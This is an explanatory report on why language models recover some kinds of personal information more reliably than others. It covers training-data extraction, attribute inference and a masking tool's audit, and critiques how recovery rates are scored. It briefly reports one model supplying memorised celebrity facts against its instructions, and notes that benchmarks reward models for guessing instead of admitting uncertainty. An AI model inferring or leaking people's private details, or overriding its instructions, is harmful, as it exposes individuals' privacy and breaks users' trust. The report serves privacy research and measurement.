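# Why language models recover some kinds of personal information more reliably than others

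## What does it mean for a language model to recover personal information?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can output personal facts about people, but their measured accuracy varies widely with the kind of fact. It is often near 100% for age and gender, and sometimes zero for ethnicity and financial details. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports both extremes in a single study.

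An attribute is a kind of fact about a person, such as age or address. Its value is the particular fact, such as 34 or Leeds. A recovery rate is the share of test cases in which a model outputs the correct value. Readers need to know the task to interpret this rate, because researchers use "recovery" and its synonyms for at least four different tasks.

### How a model produces an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

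In an invented example, Hannah Tattersall lives in Leeds. After the words "Hannah Tattersall lives in", a model might give "London" a probability of 12%, "Manchester" 6% and "Leeds" 5%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If it always picks the most probable token, it names the wrong city here. It may instead draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

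Most values take more than one token, and then the probabilities multiply. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, write the probability of a whole sequence as

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. If Hannah's email address takes four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the complete address has a probability of 0.18. A single improbable token is enough to sink the whole value.

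The probabilities can draw on three sources of information. The text given to the model may contain the answer. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may store details from the training data, which researchers call memorisation. Or the model may guess from general patterns, such as that most people called Hannah are women and many people with the surname Tattersall live in England. The weights also store these patterns, but the patterns describe populations rather than this particular Hannah.

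Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, separated these sources. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave those people the names of 995 public figures, nearly all of whom were recognised by the three commercial models tested. When a text gave an occupation, age or country that contradicted the celebrity's, no model returned the celebrity's value. Other texts left these attributes out, and the instructions called for the answer "cannot determine" in such cases. Two models complied for all three attributes. The third, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%, but never did so for invented names. In one case, it gave "entertainment" as the occupation of a person named Sheryl Crow in a text about her long walks and vegetable garden.

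Of the 359 values GPT-5.6 Luna supplied in this way, 354 were true of the celebrity. Someone checking them against public records would have marked nearly all of them correct, even though the texts supported none of them. Gender was different because all three models often inferred it from the first name, for invented people as well as famous ones. The percentages are also weak evidence of how much the weights contain, because the models were instructed to use only the text. When Wang and Song asked about the names directly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the correct age bracket for 98.1% of the celebrities it recognised.

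A guess can look the same as a memorised fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and requested an answer only if the model had one. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that was missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues add that most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards developers for building models that guess.

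### Four tasks under one name

*Reading back* is the simplest task. Suppose Hannah asks a chatbot for mortgage advice and mentions that she is 34. A researcher gives her message to a second model and asks for the writer's age. The model succeeds if it outputs "34". It only has to find the number and copy it, so its weights don't need to contain anything about her. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of test to check a privacy tool. They gave an attacking model a message and a list of the kinds of detail to look for, and it returned up to three candidates for each kind, copied word for word from the message.

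In *attribute inference*, the model infers a value from a text that does not contain it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Hannah's posts might mention the late bus to Headingley, a suburb of Leeds, and the summer of the Beijing Olympics, when she sat her GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at about sixteen. The first clue gives her city, and the second puts her birth between September 1991 and August 1992, so she would be 34 or 35 at the end of 2026.

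Formally, the model receives a text by a user and returns pairs of attribute and value, such as (location, Leeds). A pair is correct if it matches the true value for that user. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the attacker's aim as the highest accuracy over all users and attributes. However, the true values are often uncertain. Staab and colleagues labelled 520 Reddit profiles by reading them, so a correct answer in their study is one that agrees with a careful human reader.

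In the third task, *producing facts about a named person*, the researcher gives the model the name "Hannah Tattersall" and an attribute, but no text by or about her. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) ran such a test on eight models with 50 attributes, using 100 famous people and 100 invented names. An output counted as a match if all its informative words appeared in the recorded value, or if an automatic measure rated the two as close in meaning. This rule can be strict. GPT-5's answer of "Japan" for the residence of the artist Hokusai counted as wrong because the record listed Uraga, a district of a Japanese city.

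The invented names serve as a control, since no training data can contain facts about people who do not exist. Most models gave more consistent answers for the famous names than for the invented ones. But consistency is weak evidence of memorisation, because many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a telephone number, whoever the person was. For a private individual like Hannah, a correct "female" is almost no evidence of memorisation, because her first name suggests it and about half of all people are female.

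The fourth task is the *extraction or reconstruction of training data*. Unlike the others, it requires that the detail was in the training data. Suppose Hannah's dental practice trains a model on its old emails, some of which contain her name and address. Extraction means getting the model to output such details. Reconstruction means filling in a detail that someone has removed from a known email.

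Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, make a similar distinction based on the model's role. The model is a data store when it reproduces training data and an inference engine when it works from clues. With web access it can also act as a search engine, but looking Hannah up online differs from producing the answer without help. They sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and put 48.4% under leakage of training data and 5.8% under attribute inference. That imbalance may explain why people so often speak of memorisation when a model has only read a message or followed a clue.

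### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

Much of the vocabulary comes from Lukas and colleagues, who defined three kinds of leakage as games between an attacker and a model. In all three, the attacker can submit any text and see the model's probabilities for the next token.

| Game | What else the attacker has | What the attacker returns | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The number of distinct personal details in the training data | A set of details, no larger than that number | Share of the training data's details that are in the set |
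| Reconstruction | A training sentence with its personal details blanked out | One missing detail | Probability of an exact match |
| Inference | The same sentence and a list of candidates that includes the right one | One candidate from the list | Probability of an exact match |

Extraction succeeds if Hannah's name appears anywhere in the generated text, even with no connection to anything else about her. In reconstruction, the attacker might have the line "please send the new rota to", followed by a blank, and must produce her name. In inference, the attacker has the same line and a list of a hundred names, and must pick hers.

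The success rate depends heavily on the type of attack. Lukas and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small model by present standards, on case records from the European Court of Human Rights. They extracted 23% of the personal details after generating about four million tokens, and they reconstructed people's names in 18% of cases. The inference attack, which picks from a list of candidates, was right 70% of the time with 100 candidates and 51% with 500. Random guessing would have scored about 1% and 0.2%, so both the model and the list contributed a great deal to the attack's accuracy.

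"Inference" in this sense is a multiple-choice version of reconstruction. It is easy to confuse with attribute inference, which needs neither a sentence from the training data nor a list of candidate answers, and works just as well on a post that Hannah wrote yesterday, after the model was trained.

A model may reconstruct personal information correctly without having memorised it. Lukas and colleagues give the example of an email that greets a person whose name is blanked out and then praises the homepage johndoe.com. Any competent model will fill in "John Doe". They therefore excluded every case that the model got right before it was trained on the private data.

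Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested whether models reproduce personal information more often when the prompt already contains much of it. They gave multilingual models the 100 tokens that came before an email address or telephone number in the training data. They measured overlap roughly as the length of the longest run of characters shared by the target and the prompt, divided by the target's length. The largest model, mGPT3-13B, reproduced 527 email addresses, 1.08% of those tested. The average overlap was 0.90 for the successes and 0.50 for the failures. The gap was wider for telephone numbers, at 0.85 against 0.18, and many successes came from passages that already contained a fax number differing by a digit or two. Luo and colleagues conclude that most of this apparent leakage is pattern completion.

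*Leak It* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It tested Pythia-6.9B on 500 training documents that contained an email address or telephone number, giving the model 32 tries at continuing each one. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced the exact detail when given the document's own opening passage but not when given an unrelated one. By that standard, 83 documents (16.6%) leaked. This control excludes addresses that the model produces whatever the passage, but not those it assembles from a name in the correct passage, because the unrelated passage lacks that name. Some of the 83 may therefore be successes that Luo and colleagues would discount. The 32 tries also gave the model more chances than their test did, since they scored only the single most probable answer.

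### Which details identify a person

The attributes that recur in this research are age, gender, name, address, contact details (telephone numbers and email addresses), health, ethnicity and finances. Some of these identify a particular person more closely than others.

Lukas and colleagues call a detail a direct identifier if it can single out a person by itself. Their examples include a full name, home address, telephone number and email address. Quasi-identifiers, or indirect identifiers, can single out a person only in combination. They include age, gender, ethnicity, religion and occupation. Leeds has thousands of 34-year-old women, but a single postcode there may have only one who is a dental nurse. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. A model that recovers a few such attributes can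 therefore expose someone without outputting their name.

Health and finances fit less neatly into this division. Having asthma or an overdraft rarely identifies anyone, and the harm comes when the fact is linked to a person. A name can also reveal a diagnosis if the model it was extracted from was trained only on notes about cancer patients. As Staab and colleagues note, European data protection law covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, including economic and social identity, so it does not depend on this division.

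### Three proposed explanations

One proposed explanation for why models recover some attributes more often than others is frequency in the training data. If Hannah's employer is named beside her on forty web pages and her telephone number is on one, the employer should be easier to recover. A second is predictability from context. The word "Headingley" makes "Leeds" likely even if the model's training data never mentioned Hannah, while little in her posts points to her bank balance. The third is the form of the attribute. Gender is usually one word from a short list, an income can be exact or rounded, and a telephone number must have every digit right.

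Several of these explanations may apply to the same answer, but researchers can test them separately. They can compare details that appear once in the training data with details that appear many times, delete clues from a text, or compare attributes whose values have a similar shape. These comparisons work only if the task and scoring stay the same, but these often differ between published studies.

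## Where does the contrast between near-perfect and zero recovery come from?

The widest contrast between attributes comes from a test that Zhou and colleagues ran to check a privacy tool, with the task and scoring held constant. On one set of legal questions, their attacking models scored 100% for age and 0% for ethnicity. The text stated both, so the scores measure how often the models read back stated details. But each score appears to rest on a single detail in a single question, which is too little to support a general claim about either attribute.

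### How the audit worked

The tool masks a message before its writer sends it to a chatbot. GPT-4o first lists the personal details in the message and labels each with a type, such as name or age. The tool can then keep a detail, swap it for a vaguer phrase ("a country in Asia" for "China") or replace it with a placeholder. It starts with the most heavily masked version and restores details step by step until the chatbot's answer is good enough. Some chatbots need more detail than others, so Zhou and colleagues repeated this process for nine "target models", from GPT-5 to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is small enough to run on a user's device.

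The messages came from four data sets. CaseHOLD supplied 110 multiple-choice questions about court cases, and MedQA supplied 108 medical exam questions. ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots, supplied 176 and 139 messages.

To audit the masking, the researchers used two more models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini Flash 1.5, as attackers. For each type of personal information that the tool had masked, an attacker copied up to three candidates from the message and gave each a confidence between 0 and 1. The attackers did this once with the original message and once with the masked version. The scores on the original text measure only the ability to copy information from the message, not memorisation or inference.

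### The rates on the original text

The table below gives top-1 rates, the share of trials in which the attacker's first candidate is right. The brackets give the number of trials, then the number of separate details that GPT-4o had labelled with that type. For example, "75% (272; 56)" means 272 trials on 56 ages. A dash means the audit has no figure.

| Attribute | CaseHOLD (legal) | MedQA (medical) | ShareGPT (chat) | WildChat (chat) |
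|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 92% (754; 94) | – | 85% (621; 172) | 90% (621; 152) |
| Age | 100% (16; 1) | 99% (1,530; 113) | 75% (272; 56) | 69% (123; 22) |
| Gender | – | 100% (843; 58) | 100% (78; 13) | 100% (38; 7) |
| Race | 74% (68; 4) | 100% (121; 8) | 100% (13; 2) | 100% (8; 1) |
| Ethnicity | 0% (18; 1) | – | 100% (31; 5) | 63% (27; 9) |
| Health | 56% (16; 1) | 92% (1,424; 743) | 86% (83; 49) | 100% (39; 6) |
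| Financial information | 0% (18; 1) | – | 83% (54; 11) | 92% (39; 6) |
| Income | 100% (14; 1) | – | 73% (48; 8) | 73% (33; 14) |
| Address | 100% (16; 1) | – | 100% (8; 1) | – |
| Email | – | – | 100% (17; 4) | 0% (18; 2) |

The ranking of attributes by recovery rate changes from one data set to the next. In CaseHOLD, the rate for age is 100 points higher than the rates for ethnicity and financial information. In ShareGPT, ethnicity ranks highest of the three, followed by financial information and then age. In WildChat, the order is financial information, age, ethnicity. Email ranks at the top in one of these chat data sets and at the bottom in the other. Only gender is consistent, with 100% recovery in every data set where it appears.

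The extreme rates come mostly from attributes with very few details. Across all the types in the audit, including places, dates and organisations, 17 combinations of type and data set have at least 50 separate details, and their recovery rates range from 68% (organisations in CaseHOLD) to 100% (gender in MedQA). The audit's five zeros are each based on three details or fewer. Three are in the table, and the other two, both in MedQA, are for a single organisation and for some of the mentions of sexual orientation. The other three data sets each have hundreds of trials for organisations, with rates of 68%, 85% and 83%.

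### One detail, eighteen trials

CaseHOLD has one detail labelled as ethnicity. None of the nine target models needed it, so the tool masked it nine times. Two attackers then tried to recover it each time, which makes 18 trials. The other rare attributes in that data set also have two trials per masking. The tool masked the one address for eight target models (16 trials), the one income for seven (14 trials), and the four details labelled as race 34 times in all (68 trials). Zhou and colleagues do not state this rule, but it fits all seven of the rare attributes in CaseHOLD exactly.

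The "0 of 18" result therefore seems to come from testing two models nine times each on the same detail in the same legal question. The original text stayed the same across those trials, and at most the list of other types of information to look for changed. The 100% rates for age, address and income in CaseHOLD have the same weakness, since each is based on a single detail.

For 0 successes in 18 trials, the published 95% interval runs from 0% to 17.6%. It matches a standard formula, the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true rates that fit an observed count. With no successes in n trials, the upper limit is

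z² / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, so z² is about 3.84. For n = 18 this gives 3.84 / 21.84, or 17.6%. But the formula assumes that the trials are independent, as they would be if the attackers had looked for 18 different people's ethnicities in 18 different texts. With one detail, n is closer to 1, and the limit rises to 3.84 / 4.84, or 79%.

The same correction applies at the other end. When every trial succeeds, the lower limit is n / (n + z²). For age in CaseHOLD, the published limit is 80.6% from 16 trials, but it drops to 21% with n = 1. The true rate could then lie anywhere from 21% to 100% for age, and anywhere from 0% to 79% for ethnicity. These ranges overlap so widely that the two results do not show a difference between the attributes.

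Treating 18 trials as one is slightly too harsh, because repeats do not always agree. The attackers found the one health detail in CaseHOLD in 9 of 16 trials. Statisticians handle partial agreement with an effective sample size:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two repeats on the same item, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. Even at ρ = 0.5, 18 trials carry only as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and the upper limit for ethnicity is 67%.

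The email result in WildChat fits two prompts better than one, although it also looks like 18 trials on a single prompt. Six types in the two chat data sets have only one labelled detail, and for each type the number of trials equals the number of times the tool masked that detail, not twice that number. For example, the tool masked the one address in ShareGPT eight times, and the audit has 8 trials. This would be expected if the tables included only one attacker's answers. On this reading, the email figure comes from two email addresses in two messages, each tested nine times. Two failures out of two give an upper limit of 66% on the recovery rate.

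Small numbers weaken the reversed ranking too. The 31 successes out of 31 for ethnicity in ShareGPT come from at most five details, and five out of five gives a lower limit of 57%, so the true rate for ethnicity could be lower than the 75% measured for age. The audit therefore does not show that ethnicity is easier to recover than age in chat messages, or that age is easier to recover in legal questions. It does show that a ranking based on so few details can reverse when the data set changes.

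### Why the attackers missed what was in front of them

Small samples explain why a rate can be as extreme as zero, but not why capable models repeatedly failed to copy a detail from a text they had been given. The published tables contain rates and confidences but not the attackers' answers, so the explanations below are inferences.

The attackers most likely failed to recover the financial detail in CaseHOLD because they copied a different part of the question from the one GPT-4o had labelled. The best evidence for this is their mean confidence in their first candidate, which was 1.0, the maximum. They gave an answer every time and were certain of it, but were always wrong. An attacker that had found nothing would have reported little or no confidence. This seems to have happened with the one organisation in MedQA, where the recovery rate was 0% and the mean confidence was 0.0.

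Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o that financial information covers bank account numbers, investments, salaries and any other "financial statuses or activities". Suppose a legal question mentions a bankruptcy, a debt of $40,000 and a fine. GPT-4o might label only the bankruptcy, while both attackers return the debt. A human reader would accept either as financial information, but only the labelled one counts as correct. The audit also has a separate type for income, although the instructions place salaries under financial information, so an attacker could find the right words but assign them the wrong type.

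The zero recovery for ethnicity is harder to interpret. The mean confidence was 0.556, which could come from ten fully confident answers and eight blanks, but also from other mixtures. CaseHOLD has one detail labelled as ethnicity and others labelled as race. Because the two terms overlap, the attackers may have returned a word that GPT-4o had labelled as race. For the email addresses in WildChat, the mean confidence was only 0.2, so the attackers probably returned nothing in most trials, which a mismatch with the label would not explain.

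Confidence is an imperfect guide because language models often report high confidence in wrong answers. In the masked version of CaseHOLD, the attackers reported a mean confidence of 1.0 for the address, even though the tool had removed it. They may have copied the placeholder.

The labels support the idea that the answer key is faulty. The ShareGPT results list "MARITAL STATUS" and "MARITAL_STATUS" as two types, with recovery rates of 65% (55 trials) and 100% (9 trials). In MedQA, "SEXUAL ORIENTATION" was recovered in 0 of 14 trials and "SEXUAL_ORIENTATION" in 15 of 29. The two spellings evidently cover different prompts, and each covers so few that the rates differ by chance or because of some quirk in the text, not because of the underscore.

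Scoring only the first candidate also lowers some rates. For ethnicity in WildChat, the attackers included the labelled word among their three candidates in all 27 trials but listed it first in only 17, so the top-3 rate is 100% and the top-1 rate is 63%. For names in CaseHOLD, the rate rises from 92% to 99.9% with top-3 scoring. The zero rates stay at zero. None of the attackers' candidates for financial information matched.

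A similar mismatch may explain why age scores 99% in MedQA and only about 70% to 75% in the chats. Medical exam questions usually describe one patient and state the age near the beginning, in a set phrase such as "a 34-year-old woman". A chat message can mention more than one person's age. For example, a user might ask for advice about a holiday with her mother, who is 67, and a nephew who has just turned five. If GPT-4o labels one of these ages and the attacker lists another first, the trial fails. The attackers' mean confidence for age was 0.98 in ShareGPT and 0.93 in WildChat, so they could usually find some age in the chat.

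### What happens after masking

After the tool masks the text, nearly all the rates drop sharply. In WildChat, the top-1 rate falls from 90% to 0% for names, from 90% to 2% for places and from 85% to 8% for occupations. The rate for age falls to 0% in three of the four data sets and to 3% in ShareGPT. The highest remaining rates are 15% for places in CaseHOLD, 15% for financial information in ShareGPT (8 of 54 trials) and 12% for gender in MedQA. Some of these recoveries may come from second mentions that the tool left in place.

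The drop in recovery is partly due to the experiment's design. The attackers had to copy their candidates from the text, so they could not copy details that the tool had removed. A model that worked out Hannah's city from her bus route would have had to break its instructions to name it. The low scores therefore show that the tool removed the details it had labelled, but they are weak evidence that those details could not be inferred from the remaining text.

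Zhou and colleagues ran a second test that comes closer to this question. The attackers saw the masked text and a list of its placeholders and vaguer phrases, and for each one they either made one guess at the original wording or answered "Unknown". Where the tool had deleted a detail, they guessed correctly 2.7% of the time in MedQA, 5.0% in CaseHOLD, 5.1% in ShareGPT and 7.7% in WildChat. Where it had used a vaguer phrase, the rates were higher, from 5.6% in MedQA to 14.9% in ShareGPT, as one would expect, since a phrase such as "a country in Asia" narrows the choice. Zhou and colleagues don't break the results down by attribute, so the test can't show whether an age is easier to restore than an ethnicity.

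### Do larger tests find the same attributes hard?

If models really struggled with stated ethnicities or finances, that should also show up in tests with more data. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 1.4 million invented records, including medical notes, bank letters and court files, with about 39 labelled details in each. They used some of these records to test whether models can remove particular details on request. This is harder than reading details back, because the model has to find every mention of a detail and rewrite the text without changing anything else.

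GPT-5 successfully handled 90% of the details in a standard set of 1,042 records and 79% in a harder set of 1,149. A record passes only if no detail leaks, and by that measure GPT-5 succeeded with 74% of the standard set and 16% of the hard one. Kim and colleagues sorted the records by whether their own method had handled them perfectly, so neither set is a fair sample of ordinary documents.

Many of the failures were simple oversights. In 67% of GPT-5's leaks in the standard set, the detail remained in the text word for word. When instructed to remove the employer, Royal Darwin Hospital, from one letter, GPT-5 deleted the name from the body but left it in the letterhead and under the signature.

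Names and dates head the list of details that the models most often failed to remove. For GPT-5, last names account for 1.1%, full names for 1.0% and the dates of events for 1.0%. These figures appear to be shares of all failures, not error rates, so they also depend on how often each detail comes up. If 1,000 instructions require removing a name and 20 require removing a blood type, and the model misses 10% of each, it fails on 100 names and two blood types, even though its error rate is the same for both. Names and dates occur in almost every kind of record, so they would come near the top of such a list even if they were no harder to remove than other details.

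The evidence on finances is only slightly better. Business and finance records make up 13% of the whole collection and 19% of the records on which GPT-5 failed. That may mean they are somewhat harder, but the test sets may not have the same mix of records as the collection. Nothing in these results suggests a complete inability to recognise stated financial details.

### The same attribute with different values

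Reading back does vary greatly between different values of a single attribute. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real but uncommon names that are one letter away from the name of something else. Albanir resembles Albania, Versache resembles Versace, and Adomite resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into five short passages that could describe either a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site. They then asked twelve language models to list the personal details in each passage, and repeated the test with 200 of the most popular American first names for comparison.

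The table gives the share of names that four of the models recognised as belonging to a person.

| Names | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common first names | 99.6% | 97% | 99.6% | 96% |
| Resembling places | 98% | 87% | 98% | 86% |
| Resembling syndromes | 97% | 82% | 96% | 65% |
| Resembling bacteria | 93% | 71% | 91% | 36% |
| Resembling organisations | 65% | 59% | 46% | 47% |
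| Resembling minerals | 58% | 12% | 61% | 3% |

The attribute, task and model are the same down each column, yet GPT-5's recovery rate falls from 97% to 12%. A study that used common names would report that models read names back almost perfectly, while one that used only names like Adomite might report that they can hardly do it. If a study tested only one name, the rate could easily be 0%, as it was for the single ethnicity in CaseHOLD.

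The errors also resemble the suspected mismatches in the audit. The models often noticed an unusual name but assigned it to the wrong type, for example by labelling Versache a company. They frequently left out names that look like minerals, since minerals are not personal information. Pham and colleagues fixed much of this by changing the instructions. Adding one worked example, a woman called Italys whom a model might take for a place, raised the share of mineral-like names that Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised from 33% to 83%. The model could already find these names but needed a hint about what to count as a name.

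People make the same mistakes to some extent. In a survey, 204 volunteers identified 66% of the ambiguous names as human and 97% of the common ones. The researchers had picked ambiguous names that models often get wrong, so the 66% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

How common a name is online explains only part of the variation. Models generally did better on organisation-like and bacteria-like names that return more Google results. On mineral-like names, most models improved slightly as the number of results rose, then got worse. The problem also affects usernames. GPT-5-mini recognised 87% of the usernames of very active Reddit accounts, but only 37% of usernames that read like ordinary phrases, such as "day-of-the-dog".

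Newer models have closed much of the gap. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which Pham and colleagues added after the paper was accepted, recognised 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names and nearly all of the common ones. The attackers in the audit, Llama 3.1 and Gemini Flash 1.5, date from 2024. Current models would probably read the same prompts more accurately, but they would still score zero wherever they chose a different phrase from the one labelled in the answer key.

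## Can the recovery rates of two attributes be compared?

Comparing two recovery rates can be misleading, even with thousands of cases and a reliable answer key. Suppose a model gives the correct sex for 95% of the users of an online forum and the correct city for 60%. If 93% of the users are men, a program that always answers "male" would be right for 93% of them. A program that always names the most common city might be right for only 5%.

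### Correcting for the base rate

The accuracy reached by always guessing the commonest value is called the base rate. A chance-corrected score measures how much of the gap between the base rate and perfect accuracy a model closes:

(accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

A score of 0 means that the model does no better than always guessing the most common value, and 1 means that it is always right. If 90% of people share the same value for an attribute and a model is right 92% of the time, its score is 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.20. If the most common value covers 5% of people and the model is right only 60% of the time, its score is 0.55 / 0.95, or 0.58.

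On the forum, after correction for chance, the 95% recovery rate for sex becomes 0.29 and the 60% rate for city becomes 0.58, so city scores higher. If half the users were women, the same 95% would become 0.90 and sex would score higher. We therefore can't tell from the raw rates alone which attribute scores higher after correction.

The ranking also depends on how accuracy is corrected for chance. Dividing accuracy by the base rate puts city first again, because on the evenly split forum the model is 12 times as accurate as blind guessing for city and 1.9 times as accurate for sex. The chance-corrected score instead measures the share of blind guessing's errors that the model avoids.

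Base rates can be high in practice. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) presents SynthPAI, a collection of Reddit-style comments by 300 invented people, half of whom have a "medium" income. GPT-4's accuracy of 67% for income therefore corresponds to a corrected score of only about 0.33, if the people whose income the researchers scored have the same mix of incomes as all 300.

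Attacks are sometimes less accurate than the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing an attribute's most common value. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) examined older attacks, which use a trained model's outputs to infer a missing field in a person's record. Three of these attacks were less accurate than the base rate in three of the four settings tested. Imputation, which predicts the missing field from the person's other fields, also did better than the three attacks.

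A model can beat the base rate for an attribute without seeing anything the person has written. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few fields from US census records, such as a person's area, income and citizenship status, and asked it to impute a missing one. It beat the base rate for all five attributes tested, including sex and race. If Hannah Tattersall mentions that she is a dental nurse, a model can guess from her job alone that she is a woman. A fairer baseline for sex would also use her occupation.

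### What the correction misses

The corrected score can hide how well a model recovers less common values. In an invented group of 1,000 people, 900 are white and 100 are not. One model is right about all 900 white people and 20 of the others. A second is right about 840 white people and 80 of the others. Both are right 920 times, so both have an accuracy of 92% and a corrected score of 0.20. However, the second model is four times as likely to reveal the ethnicity of someone in the minority.

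A third model might find 90 of the 100 people in the minority but mislabel 200 of the white people. Its accuracy would be 79%, and its corrected score would be −1.1, even though it exposes more of the minority than either of the others.

One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each value of an attribute. The three models score 60%, 87% and 84% on this measure. Balanced accuracy matters most for attributes such as ethnicity, disability or a rare illness, where the uncommon value is often the one people want to keep private.

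### How close is close enough?

A recovery rate can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the model. These rules differ widely across four studies of attribute inference. Staab and colleagues accept an age within five years of the true one. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, use a similar rule for age but give partial credit for vague answers to open questions. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, accept any answer compatible with the truth at the level of detail they are testing. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, make the model choose from fixed lists, and warn that accuracy is not comparable between their attributes, which have from 2 to over 200 possible values.

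The table applies these rules to three invented answers about Hannah, who is 34 and lives in Leeds.

| Study | Answer "38" | Answer "30 to 40" | Answer "England" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Correct | Less precise, counted separately | Less precise, counted separately |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | Correct | Depends on the overlap of the ranges | Half credit |
| Khan and colleagues | Correct if judged close enough | Correct | Correct |
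| Kaneko and colleagues | Wrong, unless 34 and 38 share a five-year band | Not on the list | Not on the list |

A model that always answered "England" for people in Leeds would score 0%, 50% or 100% for location, depending on which of the first three rules applied.

Tolerance also raises the base rate. If ages were spread evenly from 19 to 75, always guessing the same age would be exactly right for 1 person in 57, or 2%. If guesses within five years count as correct, one guess can cover 11 ages and be right for 19% of people. Correcting for chance therefore requires a base rate calculated with the same tolerance as the accuracy.

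A vague answer can count as correct when ages are given as ranges. If both the true age and the model's answer are ranges, Staab and colleagues divide the length of the overlap by the length of the shorter range, and accept the answer if the result is at least 0.75. If the label is "30 to 35" and the model answers "20 to 60", the overlap and the shorter range are both five years long, so the result is 1 and the answer is accepted.

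Researchers can avoid a cut-off by reporting the average error. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated the ages of SynthPAI's commenters from numbers inside a language model that had processed their comments. The estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age, so the attack reduced the error by about 42%. An average error is easier to interpret than a pass rate, but it has no direct equivalent for a city or a job.

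The recovery rate for income depends in large part on how wide the income bands are. SynthPAI has four, based on US incomes: below $30,000, $30,000 to $60,000, $60,000 to $150,000, and above $150,000. Kaneko and colleagues use 16 bands, most of them $10,000 wide. If someone earns $34,000 and the model estimates $48,000, the estimate counts as correct in SynthPAI but wrong in the other study.

### Who decides whether an answer matches?

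Exact matching is too strict for places and jobs, since "Austin" and "Austin, Texas, US" are the same city. Staab and colleagues first compare the spelling of the answer and the label. If the two don't match, GPT-4 compares their meaning, and a person checks whatever GPT-4 rejects. Comparing spelling can also match two different places. "Austria" and "Australia" score about 0.93 on the 0 to 1 similarity measure they use, well above their threshold of 0.75.

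Makhlouf and colleagues use a smaller model, Gemma-4-12b, to judge open answers. Two judges may differ on whether "healthcare worker" is a correct answer for a dental nurse, and such differences affect occupation far more than sex, which has only two or three possible answers. Changing the judge can therefore change the measured gap between two attributes even if the model under test stays the same.

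Top-3 scoring can also change the gap between two attributes, because three guesses help more when there are few possible values. In the study by Staab and colleagues, it raises GPT-4's overall accuracy from 85.5% to 95.2%. If the three most common cities cover 5%, 4% and 3% of people, the base rate for top-3 scoring is 12%. For sex, two guesses cover both values, so the base rate is 100% and the score doesn't measure the model's ability to infer sex.

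In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) asked a model to infer the result of a distress questionnaire from a conversation. Its accuracy was 64.8% with one guess and 99.6% with three. As they point out, the result has only three possible levels, so three different guesses would cover all of them.

### When the model declines to answer

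Suppose a model answers for 60 people out of 100, gets 54 right and says "unknown" for the other 40. It is right in 90% of its answers and for 54% of the people. Either figure is a reasonable measure, but a reader can't compare the first figure from one study with the second from another.

Counting "unknown" as wrong also distorts comparisons between attributes. If the model guessed in the remaining 40 cases instead of answering "unknown", it would gain about 20 correct answers for sex and about two for a city with a base rate of 5%. Its recovery rate would rise from 54% to about 74% for sex, but only to about 56% for city. Guessing alone would therefore create an 18-point gap between the two attributes.

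Kaneko and colleagues score "undetermined" as a wrong answer but also report how often the model chose it. In one of their settings, GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 15% of the attributes and was right on 51% of the rest, or 43% overall. Khan and colleagues report coverage, the share of cases in which a method returns a usable answer. On a set of real Reddit histories, the rival method AutoProfiler finished for only 144 of 208 users. Its success rate was 82% on the users for whom every method finished, and 57% when the users it didn't finish were counted as failures.

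Makhlouf and colleagues handle sex differently, recording any answer other than "male" or "female" as "non-binary". If a model answered "unknown", this rule would count the answer as a claim that the person is non-binary.

### Whose attributes get scored?

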